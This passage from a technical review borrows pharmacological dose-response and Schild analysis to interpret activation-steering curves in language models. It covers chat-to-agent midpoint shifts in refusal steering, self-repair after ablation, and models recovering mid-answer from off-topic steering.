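The margins for such a test can come from the data. For *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*, laboratories tested two coded samples of the same material without knowing that they were identical. The differences between these duplicates set the margins, which allowed slopes to differ by a factor of up to 1.38. Two curves at this limit, with the same midpoint but slopes of 2 and 2.76, would still differ by 35% in the dose that gives 90% of the maximum. USP's *Design and Development of Biological Assays* recommends choosing margins by their effect on the estimated potency, which would reveal such a discrepancy. Steering researchers could measure how much slopes and plateaus vary within a single context by measuring one curve on each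 half of their prompts.

### The Schild shift

A competitive antagonist occupies the same binding site as an agonist without activating the receptor. It shifts the agonist's curve to the right, and the size of the shift follows from the equation for binding. If A and B are the concentrations of agonist and antagonist, and KA and KB are the concentrations at which each alone would occupy half the receptors, the agonist occupies a share

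A / (A + KA(1 + B/KB))

of the receptors. The antagonist has the same effect as multiplying KA by 1 + B/KB, so restoring any given occupancy takes that many times more agonist. This factor is the dose ratio DR, which *Predicting compounds that interact with the 2 known agonist-induced conformations* defines at an identical response with and without the antagonist:

DR − 1 = B / KB

A midpoint that moves from 4 to 8 gives a dose ratio (DR) of 2, so the antagonist concentration, B, equals KB. Tripling B would raise the ratio to 4 and the midpoint to 16. A Schild plot shows log(DR − 1) against log B, and the points should form a straight line with a slope of 1. *In vitro pharmacology* describes Schild analysis as a null method, like Furchgott's method for measuring affinity.

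*Murine startle mutant Nmf11 affects the structural stability of the glycine receptor* reports this test for strychnine, which blocks the glycine receptor. Three concentrations produced parallel shifts, and the Schild slopes did not differ significantly from 1. *Protease-activated receptor-2 ligands reveal orthosteric and allosteric mechanisms of receptor inhibition* compares two blockers of one receptor. The first had slopes of 1.1 and 0.9 against two agonists, as expected for a competitive antagonist. The second, AZ3451, had slopes of 0.4 and 0.3, so a tenfold increase in its concentration raised DR − 1 only 2- to 2.5-fold. This is evidence that it acts at a different site.

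A straight Schild plot is not enough to show that an antagonist is competitive. *Antagonism of propofol anesthesia by alkyl-fluorobenzene derivatives* reports roughly straight plots for two compounds that counteract an anaesthetic, but does not call them competitive antagonists. This is because the curves did not shift in parallel, the plots covered a narrow range of concentrations, and the anaesthetic acts on several receptors.

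In pharmacology, the evidence about mechanism comes from measuring how the shift in the dose-response curve grows with the amount of antagonist. Steering researchers can vary some contexts in the same way, as Bigelow and colleagues did by adding examples to the prompt. An agent scaffold, the text and code that turn a chat model into an agent, can usually only be present or absent, so the comparison gives a single shift, which could have many causes.

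### Steering in chat and in an agent

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Lucas Pinto measured eight pairs of curves in six open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each pair compared ordinary chat with ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. The tools were dummies that returned fixed answers. Pinto used the same task instruction, steering direction, layer and set of 200 prompts in both contexts. In five pairs, steering made the model refuse more often, and the measured response was the share of answers that were coherent refusals. In the other three, Pinto measured reduced refusal.

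The paper replaces a July 2026 preprint in which Pinto calculated a gain ratio for each model from a single dose, dividing the effect of steering in the agent by its effect in chat. The ratios ranged from 0.43 to 2.00, and Pinto treated them as properties of the models, some of which amplified steering while others weakened it.

With full curves, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others in all five pairs that Pinto could score, so every model in the comparison would count as an amplifier or an attenuator depending on the dose. As the dose increased, the ratio rose from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, and fell from 10.05 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.01 to 0.91 in Qwen2.5-3B. In four of the five pairs, the change with dose was larger than sampling error could explain.

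The Hill curves in the table above can't produce such a crossing, because they both start from zero and their ratio stays below 1. If the log-odds instead rise in proportion to the dose, anything that shifts the curve also changes the unsteered rate, and this makes the ratio cross 1. Suppose each unit of dose adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which start at −2 in chat and −1 in the agent. The agent's midpoint is then lower by 2. At dose 2, steering raises the rate by 15 points in chat and 23 in the agent, an agent-to-chat ratio of 1.54. At dose 16 both rates are close to 100%, but the agent started higher and had less room to rise, so the ratio is 0.83. Pinto's ratios cross 1 in the direction this predicts, rising above 1 in the one pair where the agent had the higher midpoint and falling below 1 in the other four.

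Summing over doses did not make the ratio consistent. For Llama, the ratio of the areas under the two curves was 0.97 (interval 0.94 to 0.99), so steering was reliably weaker in the agent by that measure. The ratio at the highest dose, calculated from the same outputs, was 1.11 (interval 1.06 to 1.17), so steering was reliably stronger in the agent by that measure.

Pinto also found pairs with opposite shifts and nearly the same gain. The agent's midpoint was higher in Llama and lower in Qwen2.5-7B, but the ratio was 1.00 for Llama at dose 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at dose 53, with overlapping intervals. This match came from a search through 80 combinations, nine of which had overlapping intervals. Both doses were also well above the midpoints, where ratios tend to be close to 1 whatever the shift. The example shows that opposite shifts can produce similar gains, but it doesn't show how often this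 happens.

### The midpoint shifts

Pinto proposes reporting the midpoint in the agent minus the midpoint in chat. The table gives the five pairs in which steering increased refusal. The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent midpoint to the chat midpoint.

| Model | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Shift (95% interval) | Log shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | +0.19 |
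| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | −0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to +0.8) | −0.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B (excluded) | 16.7 | 37.1 | +20.4 (18.9 to 21.8) | +0.80 |

The raw shift in Gemma is 72 times as large as in Qwen2.5-7B, but only because Gemma needed much larger coefficients. Its highest dose was 4,096, compared with 13 to 77 in the other models. On the log scale, where the unit of dose does not matter, the two shifts are almost identical. In both models, the midpoint dose for the agent was about 62% of the midpoint dose for chat.

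Of the six pairs that passed the validity checks, four had a clearly lower midpoint in the agent than in chat, one had a clearly higher midpoint, and one showed no clear change. A coefficient calibrated in chat can therefore be too strong or too weak in an agent. For example, the chat dose that makes Qwen2.5-7B refuse at half its maximal rate is 60% higher than the dose needed in the agent.

### Sideways, but not parallel

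To test whether the scaffold moves the curve sideways or changes its height, Pinto fitted two models with equal numbers of parameters to each pair of chat and agent curves. One turned the chat curve into the agent curve by changing the dose axis, and the other by rescaling the response. The change in dose fitted better in all five pairs. Gemma was not included because it was added to the study after Pinto had fixed the set for this test. A sideways shift alone captured a median of 95% of the improvement in fit gained by giving each context its own curve.

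The result is weaker without the highest doses. When Pinto dropped the doses at or above the validity ceiling, the change in dose still did better in four pairs, but the intervals excluded zero in only three. Part of the original support came from doses at which steering may no longer have measured the feature.

The curves also differ by more than a sideways shift, which would keep the horizontal distance between them the same at every response level. Pinto found that the distance at 75% of the response differed reliably from the distance at 25% in three of five pairs. In Llama, the estimated distance shrank from 1.25 at the 10% level to 0.78 at the 90% level, though the intervals overlap. Pharmacological parallelism means a constant dose ratio, which would make the distance grow with the dose, so Llama's point estimates fit it even less well than they fit a constant difference. By the standards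 for drug assays, a single relative potency would not be enough here, and reports should give the shift together with the response level at which it was measured.

The upper plateaus differed by at most 1.3 percentage points in the six valid pairs. Pinto does not conclude from this that steering is equally effective in both contexts, because a rate cannot exceed 100%, so the plateaus could be similar even if effectiveness differed.

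### A false shift and a fragile one

The largest positive shift, +20.4 in OLMo-2-7B, came from the collapsed outputs described earlier, which led the program to fit a falling curve to the agent's response. None of the 200 chat outputs at dose 43 was coherent, so that dose dropped out of the chat data but stayed in the agent data. The two midpoints therefore came from different dose ranges and marked different events, the onset of refusal in chat and the breakdown of the text in the agent.

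The confidence interval was narrow, from 18.9 to 21.8, even though the estimate was wrong, because resampling the prompts repeats the same misfit each time. Pinto exposed the problem with a simpler check, locating the dose at which the observed response crossed 50% in each context without fitting a curve. This gave a shift of −3.6. Only a quarter of 56 alternative analyses agreed on the sign for this pair, compared with at least 93% for each valid pair. Pinto treats the shift as unknown and does not offer −3.6 as the corrected value.

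The fitted shift and the observed crossing disagreed in sign in only two of the eight pairs, the same two that the validity ceiling had excluded. Eight pairs are too few to establish the check's error rate, but running it takes no extra work.

Excluding OLMo leaves Llama as the only model with a positive shift, and whether Llama's interval excludes zero depends on which doses are included. With all seven doses, the shift is +1.01 and the interval excludes zero. Two of the study's preregistrations called for dropping doses at or above the ceiling. With the remaining five, the shift is +1.35, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 1.59. The evidence that the direction of the shift differs between models is therefore weak. The evidence that the size differs is much stronger, because Qwen2.5-7B shifted by more than a third and Qwen2.5-3B hardly at all.

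The scarcity of positive shifts is not informative, because a positive (rightward) shift puts the agent's midpoint at a higher dose, where the pair is more likely to fail a validity check. Llama's shift was 88.5% of the largest value the checks allowed, so a shift 13% larger would have failed them.

### Doses that stay incomparable

Raw coefficients are hard to compare between models, so Pinto tried to put them on a common scale by dividing each chat midpoint by the typical norm of the model's residual stream. Across the six valid pairs, this reduced the spread of the midpoints from 479-fold to 21.7-fold. That removes only half of the spread on a logarithmic scale, and it missed the tenfold limit that Pinto had set in advance. Without Gemma, the normalised midpoints differed by a factor of only 2.7, so adding that one model overturned the conclusion that residual norms give a common unit.

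The Gemma results also revealed a spurious correlation in a companion document. Across seven pairs, the size of the disagreement between two estimates of the shift had a correlation of 0.89 with the difference in plateaus. When Pinto expressed each disagreement as a fraction of the shift, the correlation fell to 0.32. The original correlation arose mostly because some models used larger coefficients than others.

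### Explanations that failed

Differences in activation norm between the two contexts do not fully explain the shifts in midpoint. In all five pairs tested, the residual norm in the agent was 86% to 91% of the norm in chat, so the same coefficient was a larger relative dose in the agent. This should lower the midpoint in every pair, but Llama's midpoint rose. Where the midpoint fell, the effect of the norm difference is too small to explain the drop. A norm ratio of 0.86 would give a log shift of −0.15, about a third of the shift in Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison of sizes is the stronger argument because it does not depend on Llama.

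The unsteered activations might instead start closer to the steering direction in one context. In Llama, their cosine with the direction was −0.33 in chat and −0.18 in the agent, so the agent should have needed less steering. The calculation predicted a log shift of −0.51, but the measured shift was +0.19. Across the five pairs, this explanation predicted the wrong sign twice, too small a shift twice and too large a shift once. Pinto rejected it in three pairs, exactly the number set in advance for rejecting it overall.

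The same coefficient might also move the activations by different amounts in different contexts. In Llama, each unit of dose moved them 19% further in the agent than in chat. Correcting for this increases the shift from +1.0 to +2.1 rather than removing it. Pinto tested this explanation on only three pairs from two models, at one dose each.

Another possibility is that steered results accumulate over several turns, because models usually store intermediate results for text they have already processed. Pinto's code recomputed everything at each turn, so this could not have happened in these experiments, but it might happen in ordinary agents that reuse stored results. A follow-up run intended to test this stopped at its entry check because one version had results for 199 prompts and the other for 200.

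One remaining difference between the contexts is that the chat prompt contained a phrase encouraging the model to comply and the agent prompt did not. Removing that phrase should make refusal easier to induce, which matches the direction of the shifts in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. The earlier preprint found no clear effect from this difference, but it tested only one model at one dose, which is too little evidence to rule an effect out. Pinto planned to test whether the scaffold's format causes the shift by editing the format while keeping the information the same. The available measurement could not rank the edits, so a preliminary check failed in all six setups and the experiment never ran.

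### A prediction that failed on a new model

Pinto also tried to predict the shift without generating text, using how strongly steering changed the model's output probabilities in each context. In the original models, the predicted and measured shifts had the same rank order, and the predictions accounted for 99.9% of the variance when each of four models was left out of the fit in turn.

Before running Gemma, Pinto registered a prediction that its shift would be positive and, after normalisation, the largest of all. The fitted formula predicted a shift of +56, but the measured shift was −886, and its normalised value was below Llama's. Pinto reports the predictor as refuted.

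The earlier success was weak evidence. Four models fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, and a published measure of how sensitive a model is to disturbance had also accounted for 91% of the variance. All four shifts were negative, so always guessing "negative" would have been right. Llama, the one valid positive case, was missing from this test because its response in the agent was too weak to distinguish from noise. Registering the prediction before collecting the data made the failure visible.

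### What six small models can support

The argument against the gain ratio is the study's most secure result because it hardly depends on the models tested. Any two curves that differ by a sideways shift will give different ratios at different doses, as the invented example shows. There is also good evidence that midpoints can move a long way between chat and an agent, at least in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. The study does not show why they move or how often they would move in other models, and it tested only refusal, with a single scaffold.

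No other group has repeated the measurements. Pinto discloses that an autonomous AI research system wrote the preregistrations, built the instruments, ran the experiments and scored the results, while Pinto chose the questions and reviewed the output. The public data are sufficient to refit the curves but omit the generated text, so outsiders cannot check whether the judge labelled the answers correctly. In the paper's own audit, the "length-controlled" measure of refusal still correlated with answer length. A replication by a second group with its own judge and code would add more than further analyses of the same outputs.

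Larger models may respond differently to steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovered mid-answer while off-topic steering was still active, in 3.8% of cases compared with less than 1% for smaller models. An agent working over many turns would have more opportunities to recover, which could lower the curve's plateau as well as move its midpoint.

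The argument about single doses also applies to comparisons between models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar applied the same fixed-scale protocol to an instruction-tuned model and a sibling trained for reasoning. A direction that controlled cognitive biases in the first model did not transfer cleanly to the second. The reasoning model may not use the direction, or it may need a different dose. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a sweep of doses in both models.

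## Where the comparison with receptors fails

Receptor theory links a drug's dose-response curve to events at a receptor, so pharmacologists can often explain why the curve shifts. Pinto's shifts between chat and agent have no such explanation. The link between curve and receptor rests on five premises, listed here with the quantities that depend on them.

| Premise | What needs it |
|---|---|
| Drugs act by filling a limited number of sites | Affinity and occupancy |
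| Binding and release are in balance | Affinity as a ratio of rates, the Hill slope as a number of molecules |
| The drug is the same substance at every dose | One efficacy for the whole curve |
| Testing does not change the tissue | One curve per tissue, whatever the order of the doses |
| Different tissues contain the same receptor | Carrying affinities and efficacy ratios from one tissue to another |

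Midpoints, plateaus and shifts describe the curve itself, so researchers can report them even where a premise fails. But some failures make these numbers depend on details that a report could easily omit, such as the length of the answers.

### No sites to fill and no balance to reach

A tissue has a limited number of receptors, and a drug's effect stops growing once they are all occupied. The residual stream has no such limit, so a researcher can add a vector of length 12 or 12,000 and all of it enters the sum. Occupancy and affinity therefore have no counterpart in steering. Steering curves still level off, because later layers rescale their input or because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

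Attention is the closest thing to binding in a transformer. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it reads, and one token's share is

e^s / (e^s + Z)

where s is that token's score and Z is the sum of the same exponentials for the other tokens. This has the same form as the occupancy formula A/(A + KA), with e^s as the concentration and Z as KA. But Z changes with every prompt, so it is not a property of the feature. Steering that one token also changes s roughly in proportion to the dose, which makes the share a logistic function of the dose itself rather than a Hill curve.

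The Hill equation also assumes that binding and release happen at equal rates. A forward pass runs each layer once, and nothing in it corresponds to release, so there are no rates whose ratio could give an affinity. The Hill slope can't be read as a number of molecules either, and describes only the curve's steepness. The researcher doesn't have to wait for binding and release to balance, though, and the same input at the same dose gives the same logits every time, apart from rounding.

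### Generated text carries the effect forward

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a small intervention at the start of an answer can have a large effect by the end.

Suppose steering can make a model drift from the user's question to the subject of bridges. At dose x, the log-odds of drifting are x − 5 for each sentence, and an answer that has drifted stays on bridges because the model continues from its own text. The midpoint, the dose at which half of the answers have drifted, is 5 after one sentence but 1.7 after 20 sentences, even though the chance of drifting at dose 1.7 is only 3.4% per sentence. The share of unsteered answers that drift also rises, from 0.7% to 13%. The vector has the same effect on each sentence, so the midpoint falls by two thirds only because the answers are longer.

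The midpoint of a dose-response curve for generated text is meaningful only for a stated answer length. The log-odds of the first token do not depend on answer length, but they may not reflect the behaviour of interest.

Steering affects later tokens through the text and also through the cache, the stored results that models reuse for earlier tokens. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, to remove expressions of doubt. Across 789 answers totalling 1.93 million tokens, about 1% of tokens came directly after a steered break, where steering strongly changed probabilities. It affected the other tokens only through the cache. The effect did not fade over long answers, and random vectors of the same length did not reproduce it.

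*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that the effects of steering can outlast the steering, for example in how a model formats its final answer after reasoning. The paper does not establish whether the generated text or some lasting internal state is responsible. One way to separate them is to give the steered text to an unsteered model in a fresh run, so that the model recomputes all its internal states from the same words without the added vector.

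### The same vector at different doses

A milligram and a gram of morphine contain the same molecule. Although the vector αv has the same direction at every positive α, the activations it produces can represent different things at different doses.

The clearest example comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). The team asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lay around a loop, in the order of the week. The team then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in small steps, either along the loop or in a straight line, as ordinary steering does. The model's answer passed through the days in between when the activation followed the loop. On the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring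 days, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any single day.

If a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day, so half the dose that moves the state from Monday to Thursday does not produce a state halfway along the arc between them.

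A single efficacy value can't describe a vector that has different effects at different doses. The curve still shows the responses correctly, but its lower and upper parts may reflect different changes in the model. Features such as joy or formality may not have a curved shape like that of the days of the week, so the problem may be smaller for them.

Steering can also create activations that no text produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that it almost always does, assuming exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. A model has only countably many possible prompts, so their activations are countably many points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation almost never matches another one exactly.

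However, the theorem applies equally to a dose of a millionth and a dose of a thousand, so it cannot show which doses distort the model's computation. Whether a dose does so depends on how close the steered activation is to natural activations, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

An activation can be unnatural even when each of its features is within its native range. Grant and colleagues give a geometric proof. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although both entries have natural values. A researcher can likewise produce an unnatural activation by clamping one feature to a normal level while leaving the others at the values the prompt produced.

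Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence for three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping values within a learned subspace. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another. For the learned subspace, a training penalty that pulled altered activations toward natural ones reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In small synthetic tests, methods with less divergence worked better on new classes. The researchers caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out an effect through pathways that natural inputs never activate.

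A practical check is how far the response follows a straight line. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts, then moved a model's activations in steps from their values on the clean prompt to those on the corrupted one. A straight line predicted the change in the logit well at a quarter of the distance. At the full distance, the prediction error was about eight times larger on prompts where the model failed than on those it still answered correctly. Both endpoints came from real text, so a response can bend even between two natural activations. A bend in a steering curve is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the dose has left the natural range.

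A researcher also cannot assume that distance alone determines the damage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models capability loss with a validity factor that decreases as the steering coefficient grows. This decrease is an assumption of the model, so the random-direction and coherence tests described earlier are still necessary.

### Self-repair after ablation

If a tissue changes during an experiment, its response to the last dose is not comparable with its response to the first. Early ablation studies seemed to find a similar problem in language models, where other parts made up for what researchers removed.

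In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce that answer's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, the random disabling of components during training, could not be the cause because the model was trained without it.

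Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. Repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain the repair.

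Normalisation may account for about 30% of the measured repair. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15. Removing it leaves 14.5, but if the divisor also falls by 2%, the logit is about 14.8. The measured loss is then 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no other component's output has changed.

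More recent work suggests that much of the remaining repair is also a fixed part of the computation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models judge factual statements true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the effect on the verdict. The team set these core neurons to a dose λ, where +1 is the neurons' value on the statement, −1 is their value on its partner and 0 is halfway between.

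They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution E changed reliably with the dose and roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the change in that contribution per unit of dose. Lines fitted at doses −1, 0 and +1 predicted the contributions at −0.5 and +0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. For 52 components, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, γ was negative, so they partly opposed the core neurons even before any ablation.

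For example, suppose a core neuron adds 4λ to the verdict's logit margin and a counterweight adds 1 − 3λ, for a total of 1 + λ. In the intact model, λ is 1 and the margin is 4 − 2 = 2. When the core neuron's signal is removed, λ is 0 and the margin is 0 + 1 = 1. The core neuron's contribution falls by 4, but the margin falls by only 1, so three quarters of the loss seems to have been repaired. These two points alone can't show whether the counterweight switched on in response to the damage or changed linearly with λ. At λ = 0.5, the counterweight contributes −0.5, which is on the straight line between −2 and 1, whereas a component that switches on below some threshold would not follow a line.

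Standard ablation also gives different prompts different doses. If a neuron has a value of 5 on a statement and 1 on its partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5. If the partner's value is 4 instead, the dose is −9. Both doses overshoot the neuron's value for the opposite answer, the second by much more. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found between prompts could come from these uncontrolled doses.

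This experiment gives good evidence for fixed coupling, but it covers only one task and components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. The response is linear only between −1 and +1, and levels off beyond full reversal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation here, but the earlier figure of 30% may still be right for heads, because swapping a neuron's value need not reduce the norm of the residual stream as removing a head does.

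If compensation is a fixed function of the dose, the response curve already includes it, and the midpoint and plateau keep their meaning. But we can't infer a component's own contribution from the effect of ablating it. In the example, removing the core neuron's signal would change the behaviour by 1, which correctly measures how much the behaviour relies on that signal, but the neuron's direct contribution is 4.

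### Recovery while steering continues

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, whereas *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studied recovery over the course of an answer. The team asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while boosting a sparse-autoencoder latent unrelated to the question at every generated token. A judge model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, for instance with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

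Latents differ in potency, so the team calibrated each one's threshold to the boost at which first attempts scored 30 on average. This threshold is a dose matched on effect, like the lowest dose that flips a refusal. At these doses, 7.4% of answers from Llama-3.3-70B contained more than one attempt, and in about half of those the last attempt was better than the first, which gives the 3.8% recovery rate mentioned earlier. Without steering, the five models made no repeated attempts in 7,892 answers.

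Recovery was most common just below the threshold. Weak boosts rarely cause an error that needs correcting, while strong boosts leave the model unable to write a coherent correction. Steering along directions from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not specific to sparse autoencoders.

The team then looked for latents involved in recovery by comparing activations when answers were paired with the right question and with the wrong one. Setting the 26 resulting latents to zero reduced the share of answers with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. When random latents with similar activity were ablated instead, the share was 7.9%. The baseline and the 26-latent ablation each had almost 5,000 answers, so this is fairly strong evidence that the 26 latents contribute, but most repeated attempts still happened with them set to zero.

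The evidence that this result extends to new questions is much weaker. On 20 questions not used to find the latents, ablation lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%. Each condition had about 240 answers, so recoveries fell from about 12 to 9.

Two further controls tested whether the model was only responding to its own text. In the first, the team gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer written under steering. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. On the same questions, the steered model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections less frequent and less likely to succeed.

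The second control measured relevance after a correction, while steering was still active. Text following a natural correction scored 54.5. When the steered model instead continued from supplied on-topic text of the same length, the continuation scored 30.4, and without any such text it scored 8.7. On-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The paper discusses internal mechanisms or more helpful wording in the corrections as possible explanations for the rest. But the comparison used only answers that had recovered successfully, which gave the natural text an advantage over a fresh continuation and could explain some of the remaining difference.

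A recovery rate of 3.8% hardly changes a response curve. Suppose the share of off-topic answers follows a Hill curve from 0% to 100% with n = 2, and recovery lowers it by 3.8 points near the middle. The dose that gives 50% then rises by about 8%. When the team told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the recovery rate rose to 14.8%. A 14.8-point reduction would raise the 50% dose by 36%. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so silent recovery could add to the shift.

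Recovery from steering is more like homeostasis than drug tolerance. Homeostasis is the body's tendency to return a quantity such as temperature to a set level. Recovery is similar because an error in the text leads to a correction, but it is rare and often incomplete. Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect after repeated exposure, as when patients who take opioids for weeks need more for the same relief. Recovery is not tolerance, because steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and each conversation starts from the same state.

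Researchers can prevent one dose from affecting the next by running each in a fresh context, which is much easier than giving a tissue time to recover. In long agent sessions, however, one dose can still affect the next because text written under the first remains in the context when the dose changes.

Recovery may matter more in larger models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal blog post, describes steering Gemma 3 models of several sizes toward the false answer that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The range between the dose that produced the wrong answer and the dose that harmed coding ability was narrower in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test was small and used simple vectors. A comment on the post also suggests another explanation, that larger models store facts more redundantly, so failure to steer a model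 is not by itself evidence that it detects and corrects the intervention.

### A receptor shared between tissues

Pharmacologists can measure a drug's affinity in one tissue and use that value in another with the same receptor, because the binding site is the same protein even if the rest of the tissue differs. This also lets them compare the efficacy of two drugs across tissues.

Two language models have no such common part. Each learns its own directions in its own activation space, so a "refusal" vector from Llama has no defined meaning in Qwen, even if the two spaces have the same number of dimensions. In the four models Ahmad and colleagues studied, the relationship had the same form but different numerical values. Each model had a small core that carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict, and counterweights that responded roughly linearly. But the core was one neuron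 in Llama and two in each of the others, at different depths, and the strength of the counterweights varied widely.

Two contexts within one model are more like two tissues with a common receptor, because the weights, layer and vector are the same and only the prompt differs. A shift between chat and agent contexts is therefore well defined. A shift between models is harder to interpret, because even expressing doses in standard deviations of the native level does not make the features identical. A base model and its instruction-tuned version are an intermediate case. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same components responded in both, which makes comparing them more reasonable, but each still needs its own curve.

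One commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* objects to the analogy more broadly, arguing that drugs change general properties of the brain, whereas a steering vector can insert specific content. No drug makes people believe that they have a particular name. Another commenter replies that comparing doses is still useful. The two points are compatible, because a dose-response curve does not require drugs and steering vectors to work in the same way.

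### Fitting curves without a theory of receptors

Pharmacologists often fit these curves without making any claim about receptors. In a clinical trial, the response might be the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks, which depends on absorption, metabolism, diet and other factors besides binding. An Emax curve, which adds a Hill term to a baseline, summarises how the average response rises with dose, and its midpoint is not an estimate of affinity. Thomas and colleagues (2014) analysed clinical dose-response data from a large drug-development portfolio and found that Emax curves generally described them well. Steering researchers can likewise use the curve as a description, even though a transformer has no receptors.

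This defence covers midpoints, plateaus and shifts within the range of tested doses, provided the curve fits the data and the researcher states the prompts, the layer and the length of the answers. It also covers comparisons between contexts the researcher has measured.

The comparison with receptors does not extend to predictions that depend on a mechanism. Pharmacologists can use the binding equation to predict how much further a larger amount of a competitive antagonist will shift an agonist's curve. A steering researcher who finds that a prompt doubles the midpoint has no equivalent equation for predicting the effect of a stronger prompt. The additive rule that Bigelow and colleagues tested does allow such predictions, but it comes from experiments on language models, and it failed at larger doses.

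The success of Emax curves in drug trials is also not evidence that they suit steering. Many steering curves turn down at high doses, and others are logistic in the dose itself. A comparable record for steering would need full curves for many features and models, including curves that the Emax model fits badly. Collecting them would cost much less than running a portfolio of clinical trials.

A good fit also doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. An Emax curve could accurately describe every response to Shih and colleagues' oversized vectors, but those responses would still come from activations far outside the range that ordinary prompts produce.
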